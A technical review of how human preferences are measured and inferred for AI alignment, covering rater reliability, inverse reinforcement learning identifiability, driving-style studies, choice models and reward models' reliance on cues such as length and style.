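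Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for many constructed preferences, but argue that the same variability can have two other causes, which a random-utility model does not separate from a weak preference. The rater may have no preference, or her answers may follow something the model should not learn, such as the order of the options. They concede that richer models with settings for each rater and each item could describe such patterns, but argue that the causes still need different treatment.

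*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) presents a method that estimates how reliable each annotator is, infers a hidden true label from the annotators' conflicting answers, and gives more weight to comparisons on which they agree. This makes sense if a true label exists, but the method will infer one even when the annotators have no view or want different things.

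Systematic effects can teach a model something false about the rater, as when it learns to favour whichever option came first. Non-attitudes, where the rater has no preference, do little harm to the model. She picks each option half the time, and with enough data the model gives the two options equal rewards. But those equal rewards don't show whether she is indifferent after some thought or has never thought about the question, and a claim about what she prefers needs to distinguish the two.

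Telling a weak preference from none also takes many repeats. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. On 20 repeated pairs, a rater who picks her favourite 75 percent of the time would give the same answer both times on 12.5 pairs on average. Someone who guesses would do so on 13 or more pairs about 13 percent of the time. A study of this size can estimate how common non-attitudes are in a group, but it can't reliably identify the people who have them.

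### Kidney choices over ten sessions

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports studies that planned exact repeats of questions, which the chatbot datasets lack. Participants read about two fictional patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. They answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order. The analysis included the participants who had answered at least half of the questions, 19 in one study and 52 in another.

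In the larger study, when nearly everyone agreed on the right patient, participants made their own usual choice more than 99 percent of the time on average. On the three controversial pairs, the average was between 85.8 and 87.9 percent, so participants departed from their usual choice about 12 to 14 percent of the time. The paper's abstract gives 10 to 18 percent for controversial pairs across both studies, and its discussion gives 10 to 15 percent. Individual participants' consistency ranged from 50 to 100 percent, and only five of the 52 never changed their answer to any of the six questions.

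These figures are higher than a test–retest rate would be because they compare each answer with the person's most common answer. Someone who answered 20 times by tossing a coin would score about 59 percent on average by this method. Based on the averages and the spread between people, two answers by the same person to the same controversial pair agreed an estimated 80 percent of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions on all possible pairs. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80 percent of pairs, and models of different people agreed on about 74 percent. This gap understates how much more people resemble themselves than strangers, because the models of different people used all of their sessions, which makes those models less noisy and raises their agreement. A fairer standard for the 80 percent is a simulated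 participant who always followed the same rules, whose single-session models agreed only 88 percent of the time.

Participants took longer over the answers they changed, so haste does not seem to explain the changes. On one pair, they took 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they did not. They changed their answers more often when a model had inferred similar priorities for the two patients, but the model inferred those priorities from the same people's choices, which may account for some of the link. Weak preferences explain this pattern better than non-attitudes do.

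Boerstler and colleagues point out that some participants may have been indifferent. Someone who always considers two patients equally deserving has a stable view, even though her choices between them vary. Letting participants answer that both patients are equally deserving would reveal that view.

High agreement accuracy can hide this instability. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (Sheraz, Skorburg and colleagues, 2024) used kidney surveys of the same design, and its models predicted 86 to 92 percent of choices. Most of the pairs were random combinations of features, and many of those probably had an easy answer. Adding the stability of each participant's choices as a model input changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. A repeat rate is therefore most useful when measured on the same kind of pairs as the accuracy figure.

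### The same robot on three displays

Changing how options are displayed can affect people's answers, much as changing the wording can. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback* (de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues, 2025), 31 people watched pairs of recordings of a robot driving past obstacles and a person, and chose the drive they preferred in each pair. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs three times, once in a virtual reality headset, once in a video from above and once in a video from the viewpoint of the person the robot passed.

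| Displays compared | Same choice |
|---|---|
| Headset and video from above | 69.2% |
| Headset and first-person video | 68.6% |
| Video from above and first-person video | 67.0% |

The percentages alone do not support De Heuvel and colleagues' conclusion that preferences change between interfaces, because nobody judged the same pair twice on the same display. If each person had one fixed preference for each pair and her answer matched it 80 percent of the time on any display, two of her answers about the same pair would agree .8² + .2², or 68 percent, of the time, which is what the study found.

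The direction of the changes is better evidence. When people's choices differed between the displays, they tended to favour shorter, straighter drives on video and, in the headset, drives that left the person more room. Random errors would not produce such a pattern. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test whether it could be due to chance, because they had not controlled how the drives in each pair differed. They also trained robots on the choices from each display. The robot trained on the headset choices kept an average minimum distance of 1.33 metres from the person, compared with 1.20 metres for the one trained on choices from the overhead video.

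If the effect is real, repeating the questions can't show which set of choices to use. For a robot that will share a room with people, the choices made in the headset are probably the better ones to use, because wearing it comes closest to being in the room.

### Correcting agreement accuracy for unreliable answers

When a study reports how often raters repeat their choices, a reader can estimate how well its model matches the preferences behind them. The calculation assumes that the rater has a fixed preference for each pair, that each of her answers matches it with the same probability p, and that her errors are independent and equally likely in either direction. Two answers agree if both match her preference or both miss it. If she repeats her choice 80 percent of the time, then:

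p² + (1 − p)² = 0.80

p = (1 + √(2 × 0.80 − 1)) / 2 = 0.887

Each answer therefore matches her preference about 88.7 percent of the time. Now suppose a model has an agreement accuracy of 75 percent, and let q be the share of pairs on which it matches her preference. If its errors are independent of hers, it agrees with her answer when both are right or both are wrong:

0.75 = q × 0.887 + (1 − q) × 0.113

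q = (0.75 − 0.113) / (0.887 − 0.113) = 0.82

The model matches her preference about 82 percent of the time, more often than it matches her answers.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own past questions. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the person. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68.0 percent). The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better".

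Because of this difference, the researchers tested their reward model only on "much better" judgements, and it predicted 72.8 percent of them. Correcting for a repeat rate of 73.9 percent raises that accuracy to 83 percent. But the repeat rate comes from only 46 comparisons, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 60 to 84 percent, which would put the corrected accuracy anywhere from about 77 to 100 percent. The correction formula is also only approximate here, because participants could answer "about the same" the second time. The result covers only strong preferences, which made up 291 of the 821 judgements the researchers kept.

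### Errors that repeat

The correction fails when the same thing misleads a rater every time. Suppose that on one pair in five she prefers the shorter answer but always clicks the longer one because it looks more thorough, and that the model learns to favour the longer one too. On those pairs she always repeats her choice and the model always agrees with it, but the choice goes against her preference. If she repeats 75 percent of her choices on the other pairs and the model agrees with 68.75 percent of them, the overall rates are still 80 percent for repetition and 75 percent for agreement, the same as before.

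| | Independent errors | Repeated errors on one pair in five |
|---|---|---|
| She repeats her choice | 80% | 80% |
| The model agrees with her answers | 75% | 75% |
| Her answers match her preference | 88.7% | 68.3% |
| The model matches her preference | 82% | 61% |

The two numbers that a study can report are identical in both columns, but the model is much worse in the second.

Adding raters does not remove an error they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) explain this for raters who work under strain in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*. Suppose that strain makes raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more comforting of two answers, and that they make a fifth of their judgements under strain. They then choose the more comforting answer 3 percentage points more often overall, whether the dataset has a thousand judgements or a million. The errors average out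 only if strain pushes raters in different directions.

It is unknown whether strain has this effect. The evidence that annotation work is stressful comes mainly from people who moderate or label harmful content, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer no direct evidence that stress has changed anyone's preference judgements. They suggest checking whether raters' choices drift during a session or after distressing prompts.

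Standard evaluation may not reveal unreliable answers either. In experiments for *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators did not notice when their preferences had been swapped, and training reward models on the resulting unstable preferences produced no visible change in the usual metrics. To find an error that repeats, a researcher has to remove its suspected cause. If length might be misleading raters, for example, she can cut both answers to the same length and ask the raters again.

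## Check whether behaviour can reveal the preference

A person's answers may not reveal what she wants even if she always repeats them, because different preferences can produce the same behaviour. When they do, collecting more behaviour of the same kind won't distinguish them. A reward function is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would single it out as the one that produced the data. Researchers have studied identifiability closely for inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

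### How IRL turns a drive into weights

Suppose a computer records a woman's drives to work. IRL describes each drive as a series of states and actions. A state is the situation at one moment, such as the car's position and speed and the positions of the cars around it. An action is what she does next, such as braking. The researcher chooses features, which are measurable things about a drive that might matter to the driver. An algorithm then searches for a reward function, a set of weights on these features, that scores her actual drives at least as high as the drives she could have made instead.

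Here is an invented example with two features and three possible drives.

| Drive | Minutes | Close passes to other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 8 | 5 |
| Her usual drive | 10 | 2 |
| Slow | 15 | 1 |

Suppose each minute of a drive adds one penalty point and each close pass adds w points. Her usual drive then gets 10 + 2w points, the fast one 8 + 5w and the slow one 15 + w. Her usual drive has the lowest penalty whenever w is between 0.67 and 5. If she always picks the drive she likes best, the recordings show that she minds a close pass more than 40 extra seconds of driving and less than five extra minutes. More recordings of the same trip can't narrow this range.

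An algorithm still has to choose one answer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, recount that in the first IRL papers, Ng and Russell (2000) and Abbeel and Ng (2004) looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. If the two weights in the example have to add up to 1, that rule gives a close pass 1.75 times the weight of a minute. The rule is a sensible way to choose among weights that fit, but nothing in her driving favours 1.75 over 1 or 4.

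A robot can also copy the features without finding the right weights, an approach called feature matching. If the robot's drives and hers both average 10 minutes and two close passes, both have a weighted total of 10 + 2w, whatever w is. So the robot does as well as she does by her own standard, even though nobody knows w. This works only if the features cover everything she cares about. If she also likes gentle braking, a robot could match both averages and still brake hard at every light.

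Many mixtures of drives have the same average features. Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, chooses the most random of these mixtures. This amounts to applying the logit choice model, with β at 1, to whole drives. The model predicts that she makes her usual drive 72 percent of the time when w is 1 and 73 percent when w is 4. The rest of the time, it predicts that she nearly always takes the fast drive when w is 1 and the slow one when w is 4.

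On this assumption, we can learn more about w from her exceptions than from her habit. But the exceptions may have nothing to do with close passes. If she drives fast only on mornings when she has overslept, the method will underestimate how much she minds close passes.

### Why imitation can succeed with the wrong reward

IRL papers usually measure success by behaviour. They report how closely a system matches the features of the demonstrations, how often it predicts the route a driver takes, or how well it performs the task. A system can do well on all three with the wrong reward function. In the example, a robot that plans with w = 1 and one that plans with w = 4 both choose her usual drive, so both imitate her perfectly.

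The two robots would choose differently on a new road where the options are a 10-minute drive with three close passes and a 12-minute drive with two. With w at 1, the costs are 13 and 14, so the first robot takes the shorter drive. With w at 4, the costs are 22 and 20, so the second robot takes the longer one. At least one of them is now doing something she wouldn't want, and the earlier test didn't reveal that this could happen.

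Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the inferred reward has to match a person's intentions if the aim is to find out what she wants, but only has to help with imitation if the aim is to clone her behaviour. Good imitation therefore supports the claim "The system drives to work as she does" but leaves open whether the system has learned what she wants from a drive.

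### How much the data leave open

Ng and Russell recognised in 2000 that many reward functions fit the same behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, which makes every way of driving equally good, including the observed driver's.

A less obvious case starts with any reward function for driving, then adds 5 points whenever the car enters a tunnel and subtracts 5 whenever it leaves one. Every drive that starts and ends outside a tunnel keeps the same total, so the best drive stays the same. But someone who reads the new function step by step might conclude that the driver enjoys entering tunnels and hates leaving them. Researchers call this potential shaping. In general, it adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can assign any number to each state and the discount factor γ sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay.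 In the tunnel example, γ is 1.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which changes of this kind cannot be detected from several types of data, including demonstrations and comparisons. If an event cannot happen in the environment where a person acts, her demonstrations put no limit on its reward. Recordings from a city without snow, for example, cannot show how she feels about skidding on snow.

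They also give a test for when the ambiguity matters. The data are good enough for an intended use if all the reward functions that fit them equally well lead to the same result in that use. The ambiguity about the tunnel bonus doesn't matter for planning a drive, but it does matter for explaining to the driver what she enjoys.

Skalse and Abate applied this kind of test to the three standard IRL assumptions about behaviour: that people always act optimally, that they follow a logit rule based on the long-run value of each action, and that they follow the maximum-entropy rule. Under each assumption, the ambiguity is harmless if the system uses the learned reward in the environment where it learned it, but may not be in a new environment. A level 3 claim based on demonstrations from one environment therefore needs further evidence, even if the demonstrations were unlimited and the assumption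 about behaviour was exactly right.

### Whether simplicity separates wants from mistakes

All of this assumes that the researcher knows how the person's wants lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann dropped that assumption. They imagined an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation, and asked what the observer could infer about her reward function. In their terms, her behaviour comes from a reward function and a planner, which turns her wants into actions and includes her biases and mistakes.

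An observer can infer nothing about the reward function from the behaviour alone, because every reward function fits the behaviour with some planner. For example, the planner could ignore the reward and produce the observed behaviour regardless. A system that acts on a reward inferred this way also risks doing badly, because whatever it does, some reward function that fits the behaviour would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

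The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward function and the planner together, and found that some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- She wants nothing at all and just behaves as she does.
- At each moment, she wants precisely the action she takes.
- At each moment, she wants anything but the action she takes, and always does what she wants least.

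Each of these adds very little to a plain description of her behaviour. An explanation that most people would find reasonable, in which she has lasting aims and some familiar human weaknesses, takes a longer program. The reverse explanation, in which she has the opposite aims and a planner that works against them, is about equally simple. Comparing explanations by simplicity therefore can't distinguish a person who likes her life from one who hates it and consistently acts against her own aims.

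The argument is only partly formal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann have to assume a "reasonable" one. They don't conclude that nobody can know what anyone wants. They note that people often agree on when someone has made a mistake, and take this as a sign that people share assumptions that don't come from behaviour alone. A researcher can build such assumptions into a system, but they then partly determine which preference it identifies, so a paper should state them and give some evidence for them.

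### A 75 percent choice rate

The same difficulty fits into a single number. Suppose the woman who compares chatbot answers picks answer A over answer B 75 percent of the time. The logit choice model then gives:

β × (r_A − r_B) = log(0.75 / 0.25) = 1.10

A million more picks would make the 1.10 more precise but would not split it into its two parts. All of the following fit equally well.

| β | r_A − r_B | What she would be like |
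|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | She likes A a good deal better but chooses somewhat erratically |
| 2.2 | 0.5 | She likes A slightly better and chooses more carefully |
| −1 | −1.10 | She likes B better and usually picks the one she likes less |

If a system only has to choose for her, it doesn't matter which of the first two rows is true, because she prefers A in both. It matters once the system has to weigh her preference against someone else's. Suppose a colleague picks B over A 75 percent of the time. If β is 1 for both of them, their preferences cancel out. If β is 1 for her and 2.2 for the colleague, her preference for A (1.10) outweighs the colleague's preference for B (0.5). A study that sets β to 1 for everybody assumes that everyone is equally consistent, so it will mistake a careless person's inconsistent choices for weak preferences.

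The last row reverses the conclusion. Standard models exclude this case by requiring β to be positive, which is surely right for a person's choices as a whole but less clearly right for particular kinds of choice. For example, someone who is trying to quit smoking may still accept three out of four cigarettes offered. Either that person prefers smoking after all or regularly acts against a preference for not smoking, and the number of cigarettes accepted is consistent with both explanations.

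### What varied situations and better assumptions add

Watching people in more varied environments can reduce the ambiguity. On the new road in the driving example, the woman's choice would show whether w is above or below 2. Armstrong and Mindermann report a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that if someone acts optimally in a wide enough range of environments, the only ambiguity left is harmless, such as the scale of the rewards. This assumes that the person cares about the same things to the same degree everywhere and makes no mistakes. Varying the environment can't rule out the possibility that she always does what she wants least, since she would do so on every road.

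Another way is to model the mistakes. Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. Such a model could attribute the cigarettes to impatience. But it can find only the kinds of mistake the researcher has thought to include, and the researcher needs some independent reason to call them mistakes. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong assumptions about behaviour led to large errors in the inferred reward, and better assumptions led to smaller ones. So modelling mistakes can help even without a complete theory of human behaviour.

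The amount of progress is hard to predict, because Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in some assumptions, such as the discount factor, can have very large effects. Suppose someone is indifferent between a reward of 1 now and a certain larger reward 50 steps later. If her discount factor is 0.99, the later reward must be 1/0.99⁵⁰, or 1.65. A researcher who assumes it is 0.95 will calculate 1/0.95⁵⁰, or 13, and conclude that she values the later outcome about eight times as much as she does.

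Researchers can also combine two kinds of feedback, such as demonstrations and comparisons. This rules out reward functions that fit only one kind, so it can remove ambiguity that either kind alone would leave. It works only if both kinds reflect the same preference and the researcher has a correct account of how each arises. Studies of driving give some reason to doubt that both kinds always reflect the same preference.

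### How people drive and how they want to be driven

Researchers who use IRL to learn someone's driving style often assume that people want a self-driving car to drive as they do. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a simulator with a projection screen, steering wheel and pedals. In the first session, the students drove a 9.6-mile track. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the simulated car performed four driving tasks in each of four styles: aggressive, defensive, the student's own and another student's.

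The researchers didn't tell the students that one of the styles was their own, and they disguised it by changing the scenery and smoothing the steering. The students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own driving. The researchers also gave every style a defensiveness score based on measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at intersections.

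Nine of the 15 students preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Overall, the preferred styles were more defensive than the students' own (p = .012). The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, and on one of the other two the students on average chose a style less defensive than their own. One student, watching a replay of their own driving on that task, complained that the car left more room than they would have.

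The driving style the students preferred matched how they thought they drove much better than how they actually drove. On each task, 80 to 93 percent of them preferred the style they thought was closest to their own, but 46 to 67 percent were wrong about which style that was. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at .86 with that of the style they thought was their own, but at only .40 with that of their actual style. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

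The .86 may be too high, because the students gave both ratings in the same interview. A student who enjoyed a ride may have called it similar to her own driving for that reason, much as the classmates in Campbell and Fiske's example gave similar ratings for courtesy and honesty. The p-value is probably too low, because the test treated several answers from each student as if they came from different people. Six students chose their own style on every task, so the recordings of their driving gave some information about what they wanted. Basu and colleagues note that the students could only pick the best of four styles, which may not have included the one they wanted.

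A defender of IRL could reply that the students' preferences were the same in both sessions and only their situation had changed. A passenger can't brake, so the same dislike of danger may make them want a larger gap. That is plausible, and a reward function could include a feature for who is in control. But recordings from the driver's seat would provide no data on the weight of that feature, because the driver is always in control.

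*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues, 2024), a later study with a better simulator, found a similar preference for cautious driving. Ten of its 42 participants dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 sat in a real car cabin on a moving platform and drove along a winding rural road while the researchers secretly recorded their steering. The car then drove them along the same road in four ways: passively, in a sporty style, exactly in the middle of the lane, and with a replay of their own steering. The car controlled its own speed throughout, so the study concerns steering more than driving as a whole.

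| Style | Satisfaction (out of 10) | Trust (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | 8.34 | 3.95 |
| Middle of the lane | 7.94 | 3.89 |
| Replay of own steering | 6.96 | 3.55 |
| Sporty | 5.73 | 3.04 |

At the end, only 18 percent said they had clearly recognised the replay. Basu's explanation fits this result, but so does the simpler one that participants disliked the replay because it was badly driven. Half of them had never used a driving simulator before, and the replay reproduced their clumsiness along with their style. Haselberger and colleagues also report mixed results from earlier studies, some of which found that people prefer their own style. The evidence doesn't show that people generally dislike being driven as they drive, but it does show that a researcher can't assume they like it. Asking passengers to rate some rides is an easy way to find out.

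### Comparisons also need a theory of how people choose

People can compare two rides even if they can't demonstrate what they want, but the researcher still has to assume how they choose between them. Researchers usually assume that people comparing short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the one with the higher sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people care more about how good the decisions in a clip are. They measure this by regret, which is how much the actions in the clip reduce the highest total reward the agent could still have reached.

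Suppose a van loses 1 point per step and gains 50 when it reaches its destination. People compare two clips in which it starts five steps away and takes two steps. It moves towards the destination in the first clip and away from it in the second. The rewards add up to −2 in both, so a model based on summed rewards predicts that people choose each clip half the time. But moving away turns a five-step trip into a nine-step one, so the second clip has a regret of 4 and the first has a regret of 0. A logit model based on regret predicts that people choose the first clip 98 percent of the time.

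If people judge by regret and the researcher assumes summed rewards, the fitted reward function will be wrong. Knox and colleagues also prove that even when people do judge by summed rewards, their preferences may not determine which behaviour is best. Adding the same number to the reward for every step doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length. This does no harm with chatbot answers, because only the differences between rewards matter. But for the van, adding 2 turns a loss of 1 point per step into a gain of 1, so the best plan becomes to drive around forever.

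Another of their examples is a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. It is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A person who always prefers the clip with the higher reward will rank winning above not playing, and not playing above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. Her comparisons therefore don't show whether she would want an agent to gamble. As with the drives to work, some inconsistency in her answers would help, because how often she was inconsistent would depend on the size of the prize.

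To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught crowdworkers the rules of such a delivery game and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. They scored each model by its average loss on these answers, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.69. The model based on summed rewards had a loss of 0.62, and the one based on regret 0.57. This means the summed-reward model gave a typical answer a probability of about 54 percent and the regret model about 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

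The regret model therefore describes people's answers better, but neither model predicts them very well. With enough comparisons, both led to nearly optimal behaviour in the game, though the regret model needed fewer. The regret model also assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is easier in a delivery game than in, say, medicine. As in the CRED study, the researchers had set the goal, so the answers don't show what the participants themselves wanted.

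### When answers depend on what people think of the agent

The best route for a skilled driver, such as a fast road along a cliff, may be a bad one for a clumsy driver. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, suspected that people take the driver's skill into account when they compare clips. They showed one group a video of a self-driving car that handled traffic well, a second group a video of a car that drifted across lanes and crashed, and a third group no video. All participants then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more careful one.

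The group that had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than the group that had seen the good driving (p = .015). The effect was small: if we picked one person at random from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be more cautious about two times in three. Neither group differed significantly from the group that had seen no video. The analysis covered only 46 people per group, out of 259 recruits in total, and only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

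The result suggests that a reward model could represent a low opinion of the car as a preference for slow driving. A car using that model would keep driving slowly even after it became a better driver. The experiment doesn't fully establish this explanation, because watching a crash may also make people more nervous about driving in general. A follow-up could show the same crash but tell half the viewers that it involved a different car. If the effect depends on beliefs about this car, it should be weaker among those viewers.

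Dandekar and colleagues recommend giving people an accurate idea of what the agent can do. In simulations on a small grid with cliffs, the trained agent usually did best when the simulated judges were right about how often it made random moves. An agent that made none earned 7.92 points on average with judges who knew this, and 3.47 with judges who thought half its moves were random. The recommendation is good for training an agent, but to measure a person's preference, a researcher also has to record what that person believed about the agent, so that the model can separate the preference from the beliefs.

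### Training people to answer as the model assumes

If a preference model doesn't fit how people answer, researchers can change the model or try to influence how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tried the latter in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using the same kind of delivery game. They showed some participants each clip's summed reward or its regret, and trained others to calculate one of the two. For a third set, they changed only the question. Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", they asked which path had better immediate outcomes, to encourage people to judge by summed reward, or which reflected better decision-making, to encourage them to judge by regret.

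The table shows whether people's answers fitted the intended model better than a control group's, and whether the researchers learned a better reward function from them.

| Change | Intended model | Better fit? | Better learned reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Showing the numbers | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | Yes | No, worse |
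| Training | Regret | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, test in another | Summed reward | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, test in another | Regret | No | Yes |
| New question | Summed reward | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | Not significantly | Yes |

Showing the numbers isn't possible in practice because it requires knowing the reward function in advance. The groups for the other changes had only nine or ten people each, and the researchers judged the last column by comparing curves, without a statistical test. In another experiment, with a game that involved chance, a question meant to encourage one way of judging significantly increased the fit only for a different way. Wording clearly matters, but its effects are hard to predict.

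Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they don't change anyone's reward function, only how people use it to produce answers. This claim has some merit. IRL and reward modelling use a formula to infer rewards from people's answers, and they work better if the answers follow that formula. Every survey has instructions, and clear ones can remove differences in answers that have nothing to do with preference. The participants also knew what everything in the game was worth, so the researchers could check the learned rewards against the correct values, and in most cases the learned rewards improved.

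That check was possible only because the researchers supplied the goal, so the study can't show that training leaves people's own preferences unchanged. If someone has no settled view and works out her answer on the spot, a rule for comparing the options may become part of her view. A new question may also elicit something other than a preference. The woman with the quarrel at work might say that talking to the manager is the better decision and still prefer to wait. A model fitted to her answers would then capture her opinion about which decision is better, and a paper that called this her preference would be wrong.

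A better fit between the model and people's answers does not show that those answers reveal their preferences. People the researchers trained to add up rewards gave answers that fitted the model much better, but the reward function learned from those answers was worse. The researchers attribute this to the ambiguity of summed rewards. A close fit after such training is also not evidence that the model describes how people naturally choose, because the researchers taught them to choose that way.

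So the method probably improves the measurement when people already know what they want and only need a consistent way to express it, as in the delivery game. Whether it does so for people's own preferences remains to be shown. To test this, researchers could train a random half of the participants, learn a reward function from each person's answers, and let each person use the resulting robot for a few weeks without knowing how it had learned. If the trained half were happier with their robots and corrected them less often, the training would have helped to measure what they wanted. If they corrected their robots as often as the untrained half did, even though their answers fitted the formula better, the training would only have taught them the formula.

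## Rule out other things the model could have learned

A stable preference often correlates with something easier to detect. Suppose the woman who compares advice about quarrels at work prefers candid answers, and that candid answers tend to be longer because it takes more words to explain why a plan will fail. A model can then predict most of her picks by counting words. Its agreement accuracy might be nearly as high as that of a model that recognises candour, but it would be false to claim that it has learned she values candour. Researchers need discriminant evidence to tell the two models apart.

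### Why superficial cues predict choices

Length is one of many such cues. Headings and bullet points make an answer look organised, confidence makes it sound expert, and agreement with the user makes it pleasant to read. These cues may predict a rater's choices because they accompany something the rater wants, or because the rater responds to the cue itself.

Training doesn't distinguish these cases, since the loss depends only on the rewards, not on how the model arrived at them. If a cue and a value predict the same picks, the model will probably rely on whichever is easier to learn. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a feature's conspicuousness helps determine which goal a trained agent carries over to new situations. It compares this to the shortcuts other deep-learning models take, but cites work suggesting that much longer training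 can weaken the effect.

A model that relies on a cue can still be right about the person. If the woman wants short answers because she reads them on her phone, a model that favours short answers has learned one of her preferences, but a researcher would be wrong to call it a preference for candour.

### How to test for a cue

The simplest test is a baseline that uses only the cue. Suppose the woman picked the longer answer in 70 of the 100 test pairs. The rule "choose the longer answer" is right 70 times, so a model that is right 73 times beats it by only three pairs, which could easily be chance. *HorizonBench* (2026), which tests whether models can keep track of a user's changing preferences, reports a similar check. Five models were given each candidate question without the user's full history, to see whether surface cues were enough to find the right response.

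A strong baseline shows that a model could have relied on length, but not that it did. A researcher can learn more by looking separately at the pairs in which the woman picked the longer answer and those in which she picked the shorter one.

| Model (invented figures) | Right when she picked the longer answer (70 pairs) | Right when she picked the shorter answer (30 pairs) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
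| Always chooses the longer answer | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Relies heavily on length | 66 | 7 | 73 |
| Does not rely on length | 51 | 22 | 73 |

The last two models have the same agreement accuracy, but the one that relies on length is wrong about most of the pairs in which she picked the short answer. These errors are only a warning sign, because those 30 pairs may have been harder to predict for other reasons.

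Matched pairs of answers give clearer evidence. A researcher can write two answers that offer the same advice, one in 100 words and one in 200, and check whether the model rewards them differently. She can also keep length and tone the same and change only the advice. The hardest test is a pair in which the supposed preference favours one answer and a cue such as length favours the other, as with a short candid answer and a long evasive one. A model that has learned to reward candour rather than length will choose the short answer.

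The woman should judge these new pairs too. If she picks the long evasive answer, the researcher misunderstood her. She can also say whether the matched answers give the same advice, since it is hard to halve an answer without losing something she cares about.

### Measured effects of length and style

In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) built matched and opposed pairs on a large scale. They took questions people had asked chatbots and had GPT-4o write answers with opposing stances, for example on the importance of family. They then had the answers rewritten in 16 styles, one for each combination of long or concise, easy or hard to read, confident or hesitant, and warm or cold. Six models, two of them trained reward models, chose between the answers on behalf of 288 simulated users, each with stated values and preferred styles.

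Without information about the user, most of the models tended to choose longer, colder and harder-to-read answers, although Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose concise ones. Given the user's full profile, the best of them chose correctly about 75 percent of the time. The test included only questions that GPT-4.1 answered perfectly when given just the relevant preferences, so the full profiles contained enough information to answer them.

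In some pairs, one answer fitted only the user's values and the other fitted only her style. With no instruction about which mattered more, the models chose the answer that fitted her style about two times in three, an average gap of 33 percentage points. For one of the reward models, the gap was 46.6 points. The models still favoured style when the researchers cut the profile from about 200 statements about values and four about style to four of each. This makes it less likely that they favoured style only because the values were harder to find in the full profile.

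These results show what the models rely on, but not that their choices are wrong. The simulated users have no view on whether style or values should matter more, and a real person who asked for short answers may be annoyed by a long one even if she agrees with it. All six models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Style seems to have a smaller effect when a reward model scores ordinary answers. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied an open reward model trained partly on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people picked the more helpful or less harmful of two answers. A small language model reworded a random 1 percent of the pairs to change the tone but keep the meaning. The reward model agreed with the human choice on 74 percent of the original pairs and 71 percent of the reworded ones. When the answer that people had rejected became more positive in tone, the odds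 of a new disagreement rose by 12 percent. Clumsy rewording may account for some of the three-point drop, though the researchers checked that the meaning stayed similar.

### The Deep Value Benchmark

*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models attribute a user's choices to a value or to a superficial feature. It first gives a model examples in which the two always coincide, then has it predict a choice in which the value favors one option and the feature favors the other.

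In one item, a user chooses between AI agents for legal work. The model receives four earlier choices, and each time the user picked the agent that avoids harm and gives frequent updates.

| | Value | Superficial feature |
|---|---|---|
| Agent the user always chose | Avoids harm | Frequent updates |
| Agent the user always rejected | Corrects past errors | Updates only when necessary |
| Test option A | Avoids harm | Updates only when necessary |
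| Test option B | Corrects past errors | Frequent updates |

The benchmark counts A as the answer consistent with the user's value. A model that answers B has apparently inferred that the user cares about updates.

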